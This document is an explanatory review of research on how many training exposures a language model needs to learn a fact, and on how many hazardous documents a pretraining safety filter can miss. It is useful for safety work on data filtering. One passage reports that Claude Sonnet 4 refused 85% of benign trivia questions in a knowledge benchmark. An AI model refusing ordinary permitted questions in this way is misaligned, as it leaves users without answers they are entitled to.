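# How many times a language model must see a fact to learn it, and how much a training-data filter can miss

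## Exposures, thresholds and data filters: the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of what it can state about the world comes from pretraining, the stage in which its developers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. Developers may want to keep some knowledge out of the model, and the usual example is knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. They can try to remove the relevant documents with a filter before training starts, but filters make mistakes and leave some of them in. Whether those documents matter depends on how many times a fact must appear in the training data before the model learns it. Researchers have studied this question mostly with harmless material, such as capital cities or fictional governments of Mars.

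### Pretraining, steps and checkpoints

Before pretraining, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then has to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm computes the loss using only the probability of the token that actually came next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines the loss as the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, to reduce the loss.

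This procedure is the same for facts as for any other text. Training on the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" makes the model slightly more likely to predict "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", and the same mechanism teaches it where to put commas.

The algorithm averages the loss over a large batch of text, then changes the weights once for the whole batch. Each change is a training step. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists a released copy of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, that had completed 928,646 steps after 3,896 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens a step. A ten-token sentence that states a fact is therefore about one part in 420,000 of the text used in a single step. Its effect on the weights is small, and later steps on unrelated text can partly undo it.

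A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save part-way through training. Checkpoints let a researcher ask the model the same question after 80 billion tokens and again after 3,050 billion, or restart training from the middle with something added to the data. Companies with closed models seldom describe their training data in detail, so this kind of work relies on open projects. For instance, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of their models along with the data.

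### Testing for a fact

In a made-up example, a model has to continue the words "The capital of Australia is". It gives Sydney a probability of 40% and Canberra 30%, and spreads the rest over everything else. At an earlier checkpoint, it gave Canberra 1%. Researchers have four common ways to test whether a model knows a fact, and they don't all give the same answer for this model.

They can read off the log probability of the right answer. For Canberra it has risen from −4.6 to −1.2, a large gain. If an answer has several tokens, as "Charles Darwin" does, they add the tokens' log probabilities. This is the most sensitive of the tests, but it has no natural threshold for counting a fact as learned.

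In a cloze completion, the model fills the gap at the end of the sentence. If the software always takes the most probable continuation, the model answers Sydney and fails. Researchers also use cloze sentences without asking for a completion. For example, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, write their test items as cloze sentences and measure the log probability of the missing phrase.

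Multiple-choice tests come in two forms. In one, the researcher attaches each option to the question separately and takes the option with the highest score. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) uses a question set of this kind called BEAR, with one full sentence for each candidate answer. The model in the example passes when the options are Canberra, Vienna, Lima and Ottawa. If Sydney replaces Vienna, the same model fails. In the other form, the researcher lists the options under letters and takes the most probable letter, so the model also has to connect letters with answers, and the order of the list can affect the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains that order cannot matter in the first form, because the model is never shown the other options. In both forms, a blind guess among four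 options is right a quarter of the time.

The last test is the free answer, in which the model writes a reply and a program compares it with a list of accepted answers. If the software draws each token at random according to its probability, the reply is Canberra about three times in ten. Under exact matching, a reply of "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" may count as wrong. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that such a test can be no better than its list of accepted answers. Scores based on probability have a similar weakness because they depend on the exact tokens, so two wordings of the same answer can get different scores.

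Christoph and colleagues doubt that "learning a fact" has a clear yes-or-no definition. A model can answer correctly at one checkpoint and incorrectly after more training. It can also infer the right answer from other facts without having seen the fact itself. It is therefore safer to use measures defined by a specific test. Recall accuracy is the share of tested facts that a model states correctly. An exposure threshold is the number of times a model must see a fact before it passes a given test, and it depends on the model, the training data and the test. The threshold will be much lower if the test requires only a rise in log probability than if it requires the model to write the answer.

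When the knowledge is dangerous, the stricter tests may make a model seem safer than it is. Someone who asked the model for Australia's capital five times, sampling a new answer each time, would have about an 83% chance of getting Canberra at least once. They would still have to recognize that Canberra was the right answer and Sydney was not, which is easy for capitals but may be hard for laboratory work.

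### Documents, copies and exposures

An exposure to a fact is one training update on text that states it. Chang and colleagues count exposures by recording the steps at which the batch contained each passage, so two copies in the same batch count as one exposure.

People often use easier counts in place of the number of exposures, and the differences can be large. For example, a corpus might have 1,000 pages that mention Canberra. Most are about football results or the weather, but 200 say that it is the capital of Australia. Of those 200, 120 are copies of a single encyclopedia entry, so there are 81 distinct texts. If the developers keep only one copy of the entry and then train on the whole corpus twice, the model gets 162 exposures, assuming that no two fall in the same step, whereas a count of mentions would give 1,000.

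When Ettinger and colleagues prepared the web text for Olmo 3, they found that 67% of the documents were exact duplicates of others, and deleting these cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies and repeated passages brought it down to 9.7 billion. They then repeated some pages, favouring those with high quality scores and allowing up to seven copies of a page. In one example, they dropped the worst 40% of the material and used the best 5% seven times. A fact that appeared on fifty identical web pages could thus end up with seven exposures, or with none. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a different rule, under which the developers first remove duplicates and then repeat a document according to how many duplicates it once had, which restores some of the weight of popular pages. The same web page can therefore lead to quite different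 numbers of exposures for two models, so estimating exposures from a count of documents requires knowing the training recipe.

Even the number of documents that state a fact is usually an estimate, because nobody can read billions of pages. Christoph and colleagues count every sentence that contains both names in a fact, allowing for aliases. They give the example of a sentence describing the Boeing 747 as the work of Boeing Commercial Airplanes. This method also counts sentences that contain both names without stating the relation between them, and it misses statements that leave a name to the context, such as "it is the country's capital". They claim only that the relative frequencies should be about right.

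However one counts, a small number of facts appear very often in the training data, and a very large number appear only a handful of times each. This second group is called the long tail. A filter that removes most of the documents on a subject moves well-documented facts into the long tail.

### Filters and what they miss

A pretraining filter is a program that removes some documents from the training data before training. Most filtering improves quality by removing duplicates, boilerplate and spam. Safety filters look for toxic text or particular subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one that targets proxy knowledge about biological threats, meaning less harmful knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. Its first stage is a blocklist. Documents with two or fewer of the listed terms, which make up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training data. A classifier,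 a smaller model trained to sort texts, then examines the rest so that ordinary biology isn't removed along with the target material. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model. Other filters remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document.

Removing a harmless document is a false positive, and leaving a target document in the data is a miss. The miss rate is the share of target documents (or target tokens) that the filter misses, and the missed documents are called residual documents. A filter with a 1% miss rate on 10,000 target documents leaves 100 residual documents.

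Developers can lower the miss rate by making the filter remove documents on weaker evidence, but this increases false positives, the harmless documents removed by mistake. If the 10,000 target documents are in a corpus of 10 million, a filter that wrongly removes 1% of the other 9.99 million deletes 99,900 harmless documents, about ten for every target document. Developers sometimes accept that loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects models trained on it, used a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, because the researchers wanted to remove nearly all such writing. The paper describes the filter as probably unsuitable for a production model.

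The miss rate can't always be worked out from a classifier's published scores. Engineers often give a single figure, F1, which combines recall, the share of target documents caught (unrelated to a language model's recall of facts), with precision, the share of flagged documents that are targets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.941 on test data for a document classifier. If precision and recall are equal, the miss rate is 5.9%. But the same F1 could also mean a miss rate of zero, if about 11% of the flagged documents are harmless, or of about 11%, if none are. Out of 10,000 target documents, the filter could therefore miss anywhere from zero to more than 1,100. The score also depends on how the targets were labelled. The labels for this classifier's training came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and any kind of document that it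 failed to label as a target will not count as a miss.

What the model learns depends on how the residual documents are divided among facts, as well as on how many there are. The 100 documents in the example might cover fifty separate facts, with two documents for each. One pass over the data would then give each fact two exposures, and if the developers train on those pages seven times, each fact gets fourteen. Or all 100 documents might state the same fact, which would then get 100 exposures in a single pass. There is little reason to expect an even spread, because a classifier that misses one document for its unusual wording is likely to miss others like it.

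The question is whether a filter leaves enough exposures to a fact for a model to learn it. Filtering and fact learning have mostly been studied by different researchers. Those who build filters count the documents or tokens removed and test the finished model on the whole subject, while those who study fact learning count exposures to single harmless facts, usually without a filter. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of missed hazardous documents fact by fact, so any estimate of how many documents a filter can miss before the model learns a fact has to be inferred by combining the two sets of results.

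## Question answering and the number of supporting documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts the pretraining documents relevant to the answer to each of a set of trivia questions, and compares the counts with the accuracy of several language models. The counts are rough, and later researchers got better ones by tracking facts across saved checkpoints, or by inventing facts and controlling every exposure. But this study covers real facts in the training data of models with up to 176 billion parameters (weights).

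### Which documents count as relevant

The researchers used entity linking, in which software finds the names in a text and gives each one an identifier. "Dante" in a question and "Dante Alighieri" in a document should get the same identifier. The researchers ran the software over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

For each question, the researchers then chose one entity from the question and one from the accepted answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the entities are Dante and Florence, and any document that contains both counts as relevant. If a question has several names, the program takes the one that appears most often alongside the answer. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the software had missed something. This was reasonable, but it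 leaves no baseline for how often a model answers correctly without having seen the two names together.

The researchers also counted documents containing only one of the two names. Accuracy rises with these counts too, but not for questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents. Famous names seem to help mainly because they appear in more documents with the answer.

### Accuracy at low and high counts

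The main tests used BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 20 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples and a new question to answer. The model generated its answer by always taking the most probable next token, and the answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

On TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, the biggest BLOOM model got about 25% right on questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% right on those with around 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. The biggest BLOOM model was also over four times as accurate as the smallest on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-Neo, and again on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

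Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and the GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when given the right Wikipedia paragraph. Since the models could answer these questions fairly easily with the text, their difficulty without it lay in what they had retained from training.

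To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They picked 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference.

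The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. A weaker model loses the most accuracy on questions it would otherwise have got right, so some of the drop may come from the shorter training. The experiment also resembles a filter that misses nothing, because the researchers didn't leave ten or a hundred of the documents in place. It therefore can't show how much accuracy a few remaining documents would restore.

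Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). If the line continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. The figure in the paper's introduction is 10^15 for competitive accuracy on rare questions, a thousand times fewer, and according to the appendix the answer changes with the models and questions used. Since 10^18 is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, the line is good evidence only that larger models in this family knew more rare facts.

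### Why the counts are too high

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 questions, each with one relevant document, and read the documents. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% had some useful information, and 40% had none. One example question is about the tallest brick building of 1930, designed by William Van Alen. A page that names him as the architect of the Chrysler Building helps somewhat, but it doesn't say that the building was the tallest of its kind.

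This makes the apparent exposure threshold too high. Suppose a model reaches some chosen accuracy on facts with 300 relevant documents. If a third of those documents state the fact, the model needed only about 100 statements of it. A document that a filter misses on a dangerous subject may well state the dangerous fact outright, so a developer who assumed the filter could safely miss 300 documents would be allowing three times too many.

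Dividing every count by three would be too simple, because the 33% is an average over the sampled questions and could be quite different for facts with ten documents than for facts with ten thousand. Documents that don't state the fact may also help the model answer correctly. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between learning that two names tend to appear together and learning the relation between them. A model that has learned only the first will favour Paris after both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", but it would still get the trivia question right. If the other 200 documents in the example helped in this way, 100 plain statements alone would not have been enough, and the true threshold is somewhere between 100 and 300.

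Other errors lower the counts. The hand check could find documents that the software had wrongly included, but not any statements it had missed. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, the researchers counted only the English part of the training data, although the model may have learned some facts from other languages. They also counted a document once even if it stated the fact several times. Only the overcounting has been measured, and it is large, so the counts are more likely too high than too low.

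Long documents cause little of the excess. Training software cuts documents into sequences of fixed length, so two names on the same web page may never appear in the same sequence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares counts of name pairs in whole documents with counts inside OLMo's training batches, and the batch counts are only about 6% lower. Most of the excess comes from text that contains both names but doesn't state the fact.

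### A formula for size and frequency

Kandpal and colleagues plotted accuracy separately against document count and model size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined the two for one kind of fact, the details of scholarly publications. They asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. A verification service searched for each reference in bibliographic databases and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the accuracy of these details with the work's relevance to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the service, so the other four checked its ratings against those of human reviewers, who agreed with 94.4% of them.

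The main analysis used 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19.

P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the coefficients to give sensible scores. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. A sigmoid function converts z into a score. Its curve is S-shaped, stays between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when z is zero.

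Smith and colleagues motivate the curve with an idea about how networks store facts. A model has to hold more facts than it has separate directions to represent them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. More training text on a fact should strengthen its signal, and more parameters should reduce the interference. They don't present this as a proof of the formula, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

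The curve starts at a floor, where models invent references from a template. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years. As the curve rises, models increasingly name real works but often get details wrong. The share of Llama's references that passed every check rose from 30% with 8 billion parameters to 72% with 405 billion. The curve then flattens towards a ceiling. Several of the largest closed models scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.847, so the ceiling may be higher than those scores suggest.

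For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the size term is 2.73 and the topic term is 1.84, so z is −0.62 and the predicted quality is 0.35. If the topic has only 1,000 works, z falls by 0.46 and the quality drops to 0.25. Getting back to 0.35 requires 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.05 times as many parameters, or about 143 billion. A model ten times larger should do equally well on a topic with about 1,650 times fewer works.

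That second figure does not mean that a model ten times larger needs 1,650 times fewer exposures to a fact. A topic with ten times as many papers gives a model more papers to know about, but other texts usually cite any one of them far less than ten times as often. The models also chose which ten works to list, so they could stick to famous ones. A catalogue is also only a stand-in for training data, and such stand-ins can be unreliable. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between how often an entity appears in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often it appears in Dolma, a pretraining corpus (both on a logarithmic scale).

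The formula explains about 60% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B 0.05 (with its reasoning mode off), though the formula predicts the same score for both. Extrapolation is also unreliable. Smith and colleagues estimate that a quality of 0.90 on their rarest topic, which has 32 works, would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

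Citation counts come closer to measuring exposure to single facts, since frequently cited papers should appear more often in training data. Among the references that each model got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model's correct references were typically to less-cited papers, as one would expect if it needed fewer exposures to learn a fact.

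### Choosing a threshold on a smooth curve

Accuracy rises gradually with frequency in all of these curves, so any threshold depends on the accuracy someone chooses to count as success. Smith and colleagues set the recall threshold at a quality of 0.5, the steepest point of the sigmoid, but a user of the model has no particular reason to care about that point. The table shows how many works a topic needs, according to their formula, to reach each of three levels of quality.

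| Model size | Quality 0.4 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 29,000 works | 220,000 works | 1.7 million works |
| 405 billion parameters | 100 works | 780 works | 6,000 works |

Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the requirement almost sixtyfold for either model.

Christoph and colleagues ran into the same problem with individual facts. They trained eight small models, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and tested them with BEAR, a multiple-choice test. The models scored between 26% and 33% on facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and between 79% and 89% on more frequent facts. The researchers chose that dividing line themselves, and they argue for a continuous curve rather than a threshold near 1,000. Their curve gives the probability of a correct answer as 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α, where x is the number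 of matching sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns. For their best model, α is 0.120, and the curve reaches 50% at about 110 sentences and 60% at about 710. For the weakest, α is 0.084, and the curve reaches 50% at about 840 sentences.

The curve starts at 12% accuracy for facts with no matching sentences, because models can guess some answers or work them out from other facts. It underestimates accuracy for facts with many matching sentences, so it is a poor guide to how many sentences are needed for high accuracy. For the best model, it predicts 78% at 100,000 sentences, but that model scored 85% across all facts with more than 1,024.

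These accuracies are averages over many facts. An accuracy of 50% at 110 sentences could mean that the model has an even chance of answering correctly about each fact, or that it knows half the facts perfectly and the other half not at all. In the second case, each fact might have a sharp threshold, and the average could look smooth because the thresholds vary widely. The model would then learn some facts from far fewer documents missed by the filter than the average would lead a developer to expect. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would therefore have reason to focus on the facts that are easiest to learn and to choose a low accuracy level as the cut-off.

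### How far newer models reach

BLOOM dates from 2022, and more recent models know much rarer facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions that a model can't easily answer by reasoning, such as the year a small museum opened. The benchmark began with 1,400 questions, which Li sorted into seven tiers of difficulty by running six reference models of increasing size. A question is in the sixth tier if Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, got it wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right, and in the seventh if all six models got it wrong.

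In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the first version's questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that its code handled negative scores differently from the way the paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had knowingly released the paper prematurely, and later published a revision that removed 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The size estimates are still very uncertain, but the revised accuracy scores are more useful because they are the share of questions answered correctly, with half credit for some partial answers.

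In the revised version, GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the sixth tier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%, or 46% when it could reason before answering. On the seventh tier, the best models reached 22–28%, though some of that is luck and at least nine of the questions were too easy, including one about which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. Li didn't count documents, so these results don't show how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, but they suggest that the estimate of 10^18 parameters extrapolated from BLOOM was far too high.

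A model can score low because it refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, whereas its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and scored much higher overall. Refusals also make it hard to tell whether a training-data filter has kept a model from learning a fact.

Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Among models of the same size, newer ones were not measurably more accurate than older ones, and this result held in all of Sturb and LawrenceC's checks. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small models have improved quickly from year to year. Open models have therefore come to know more rare facts mainly because the largest ones have become larger.

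Li also found that models gave the right name for obscure entities 30% of the time and the right founding or opening year 26% of the time. For prominent entities, the figures were 73% and 47%. This bears on the counting problem because most pages that name a famous bridge don't say when it opened. The same is likely true of a hazardous subject. Many of the documents a filter misses may name a material or a technique, but only a few may give the detail that matters.

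## Real facts followed through saved checkpoints

Researchers can test a series of checkpoints from the same training run to find out when a model learned a fact and whether it later lost it, which testing only the finished model doesn't show. If they also know what text the model was trained on between checkpoints, they can compare how many times a fact appeared with when the model began to answer correctly.

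### When a model learns common facts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. They took one every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then one every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, when the model had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Their 1,197 facts cover 12 relations, such as capitals, religions and places of birth, in 12 languages. The model had to complete prompts such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:", and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name. The researchers estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents in the training corpus that contain both of its names. Like the counts of Kandpal and colleagues, theirs include documents that mention both names without stating the fact.

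Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000, after 209 billion tokens, and barely rose over the next 1.5 trillion. The link with frequency also appeared early. Across all languages, the probability of a correct answer correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the document count at 5,000 and 10,000 steps, but the correlation was 0.95 by 30,000 steps and 0.93 at 400,000. These probabilities must be averages over groups of facts, since a single answer is either right or wrong, so the correlation is a much poorer guide to any one fact.

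The researchers used the count for the whole corpus for every checkpoint. At step 30,000, the model had seen less than a tenth of the text it would see by step 400,000. If a fact appeared 1,000 times by step 400,000, at an even rate, it had appeared only about 75 times by step 30,000.

Most of the English questions were about well-documented facts, so the early plateau doesn't mean that a model learns few facts after 200 billion tokens. Capitals and continents alone make up 424 of the 1,197 questions. In one analysis, Liu and colleagues removed facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the languages, which left 914 in English. Only 18 of these appeared in fewer than 108 documents. The model got seven of the 18 right, and 740 of the other 896.

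The figure of 108 is the cut-off that best separates the English facts the model knew from those it didn't. It is almost useless as an exposure threshold, because it classifies the 914 facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while assuming that the model knew every fact would be right 81.7% of the time. When the researchers repeated the search on random samples of facts, the best cut-off was usually between 1 and 146. For Arabic, the best cut-off was 3,485 documents, and only one fact was above it.

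### Rare facts answered through other languages

The model answered 210 of the Arabic questions correctly, and 209 of them were about facts below the Arabic cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such answers to transfer from English, where the same facts usually appear far more often. To check, they compared the model's internal representation of each prompt with that of its English translation. After about 50,000 steps, the two representations were more similar for rare facts that the model knew than for rare facts that it didn't. But similarity also rose for the unknown facts, so it wasn't enough by itself to produce a correct answer.

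Some of the 209 may be lucky guesses. The correct answers on rare facts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a model can do fairly well by guessing a common one.

If transfer explains even part of the result, removing only the Arabic documents on a subject might leave the model still able to answer questions about it in Arabic. The corpus is mostly English, so the study doesn't show how well knowledge would transfer from a few missed Arabic documents to answers in English.

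### Matching facts to training steps

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, got closer to counting exposures by annotating all of English Wikipedia before training on it. An article about a football player may call his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and a search for the full name finds only the first. The researchers combined Wikipedia's links with entity linking and with coreference resolution, which works out what a pronoun or description refers to. This gave them 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities. They split the text into 10.5 million chunks and recorded the training step at which the model saw each one.

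When many chunks were retrieved for an entity, another language model judged that at least 97% of them referred to that entity. The figure fell to 27% for a case-insensitive search that used every known alias. But the annotations don't record how two entities are related, so some overcounting remains.

The researchers trained models with 170 million to one billion parameters for one to six passes over 3.6 billion tokens of text. Their best score on PopQA, a question set dominated by obscure entities, was 7.4%. The score was 66% on questions whose two entities appear together in more than 1,000 chunks. In six passes, a model sees such a pair more than 6,000 times. OLMo-1B, trained on far more text, scored 10.4% overall and the same 66% on the frequent pairs. The number of shared chunks predicted accuracy better than page views or the count for either entity alone.

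### Learning and forgetting between checkpoints

Gottesman and colleagues tested the one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, a little under a fifth of a pass through Wikipedia. For each interval, they took the facts whose two entities had appeared together in the training text and grouped them by how many chunks contained both. They then recorded which facts the model had started or stopped answering correctly.

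The model learned a lot in the first 20,000 steps, and afterwards it kept gaining some facts and losing others. The share of newly learned facts rose with frequency, but so did the share of forgotten facts. Frequent facts still had the larger net gain. The researchers couldn't explain why forgetting increased with frequency.

Part of the explanation may be that they appear to have calculated both shares out of all the facts seen in an interval, including those the model didn't know and so couldn't forget. Suppose the model knows 60 of 100 frequent facts and loses six, and knows five of 100 rare facts and loses two. The share forgotten is 6% for frequent facts and 2% for rare ones, even though the model lost 10% of the frequent facts it knew and 40% of the rare ones. Some of the losses may also reflect very small changes in probability. If the probability of Canberra slips from 36% to 34%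 while Sydney stays at 35%, a test that takes only the most probable answer will count the fact as forgotten.

Researchers have seen a similar pattern when they train an existing model further on new documents. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models repeatedly learned and then lost facts about frequent entities, and learned little about rare ones. One Llama model made 100 passes over the same documents. Its factual accuracy peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its predictions of the training text never got worse. The same collapse may not happen in pretraining, where the data is much more varied. But *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) cites evidence that models forget during ordinary pretraining, losing the ability to predict particular tokens at rates that depend on how common the tokens are. If a developer releases intermediate checkpoints,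 as Ettinger and colleagues did with Olmo 3, testing only the final model may miss hazardous facts that an earlier checkpoint can still state.

The timing of exposures may matter too, but the LMEnt results are hard to interpret. The model gained the most facts near the end of training, on its sixth pass through the data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, fell after the first 1,000 steps, so the model might have been expected to learn less from each later exposure. The last few exposures may have completed what earlier ones began. Smaller changes also do less damage to what a model has already learned. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether a document that a filter misses is more dangerous late in training than early.

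The models learned facts better from text that names the entities than from text that refers to them with pronouns or descriptions. A blocklist is more likely to miss a document that avoids the usual terms, but that document may also teach the model less.

Learning and forgetting also differed between relations, probably in part because some relations have far fewer plausible answers than others. For example, a person's religion is easier to guess than their place of birth.

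### How much an exposure is worth

Christoph and colleagues trained models for one pass over about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and saved 42 checkpoints from each run. At each checkpoint, they counted how many sentences matching each fact the model had seen so far. For facts with few matches, accuracy at a given count rose early in training and then changed little. A model seems to need some general language ability before it can learn facts efficiently, and after that the number of exposures it needs stays roughly the same. This fits the idea that the late gains in LMEnt came from accumulated exposures.

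They also compared four network designs. GPT-2 and Llama are both transformers, the standard design for language models. xLSTM is a recurrent network, which processes text in order and carries a summary forward. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which works similarly. The table shows about how many matching sentences each model needs to reach 50% accuracy, according to the curve they fitted to results on the BEAR multiple-choice test.

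| Architecture | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 840 sentences (209 million parameters) | 320 sentences (355 million) |
| Llama | 240 sentences (208 million) | 110 sentences (360 million) |
| xLSTM | 710 sentences (247 million) | 280 sentences (406 million) |
| Mamba-2 | 660 sentences (172 million) | 210 sentences (432 million) |

The smaller Llama model needs less than a third as many sentences as a GPT-2 model of the same size, and fewer than the larger GPT-2 and xLSTM models. The researchers trained each model only once, and the smaller Llama has 36 layers where GPT-2 has 24, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer can't assume that one model's exposure threshold applies to another model with the same number of parameters.

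Changing the questions had an even larger effect. The best model's curve reaches 50% at 110 sentences on BEAR, but at about 810 on BEAR-big, a larger question set that includes BEAR. The model and its training data are the same.

The two Wikipedia studies seem to conflict on which facts a larger model learns better. Christoph and colleagues found that model size helped with facts that had up to about 128 matching sentences. It made no consistent difference for facts with more than 1,024, on which the smaller Llama scored 88.7%, higher than every larger model. In LMEnt, size helped with pairs that shared at least 100 chunks and made little difference for pairs that shared fewer.

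Differences between the tests may explain much of this. BEAR is multiple-choice, whereas the LMEnt models had to produce their PopQA answers themselves, so weak knowledge of a rare fact could raise a BEAR score without changing a PopQA score.

### Why frequency may not be the cause

All three studies compared facts that were already common with facts that were already rare, without changing how often any fact appeared. Common facts also tend to appear in more wordings and more kinds of source, and the model sees more related text from which it could work out the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that showing cause and effect would take controlled changes to the training data. *Natural Ungrokking* describes an experiment of this kind for grammar, which varied how often a model saw evidence of subject–verb agreement. The model's use of the rule followed that frequency.

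Checkpoints remove part of the problem, because researchers can compare a model's answers about the same fact before and after an exposure. A name that is hard to spell is equally hard at both checkpoints. But the model also trained on about 650 million tokens of other text between two of the LMEnt tests, so general improvement could explain a newly correct answer.

A filter might reduce the number of documents containing a hazardous fact from 5,000 to 50 but leave most of the surrounding science in place. The model would still learn what the terms mean and how they relate, so it might need fewer exposures to this fact than to an obscure one that only ever appeared in 50 documents.

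In natural data, common facts also have shorter gaps between exposures. If 100 documents state a fact and are spread evenly over 1.7 trillion tokens, the OLMo model sees it about once every 4,000 steps. With 10,000 documents, it sees the fact about every 40 steps. Better recall of the more common fact could come from more exposures or from less time to forget between them. To separate these explanations, researchers have to control when the model sees a fact as well as how often.

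## Invented facts inserted into OLMo's training

Chang and colleagues controlled the number and timing of exposures. They resumed OLMo's training from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about people, places and governments that don't exist. The model couldn't have read about these before, so whatever it knew about them came from the inserted text. The researchers measured the log probability of the invented facts at every step to see how much each exposure raised it and how quickly the model lost that gain.

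### The passages and the schedule

GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages, using descriptions from Wikipedia as templates. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, whose prime minister, Zorgon, hands power to the planet's 50 provinces while his deputy, Calidus, negotiates with the moon Deimos. Each passage comes with 15 cloze sentences, for a total of 1,800.

The sentences test three depths of knowledge. For memorization, the researchers took five sentences straight from the passage and removed the last phrase of each. For semantic generalization, they kept the same missing phrases and had GPT-4 reword the rest of each sentence. For compositional generalization, the model has to combine several sentences of the passage to complete a new one. One sentence about Mars ends by describing a political reform "under Zorgon's leadership", and the test measures the log probability of the last two words.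 Other missing phrases from the same passage, such as "Martian cycle" and "Mars' inhabitants", are less clearly facts, and a model could partly guess them once it had picked up the style.

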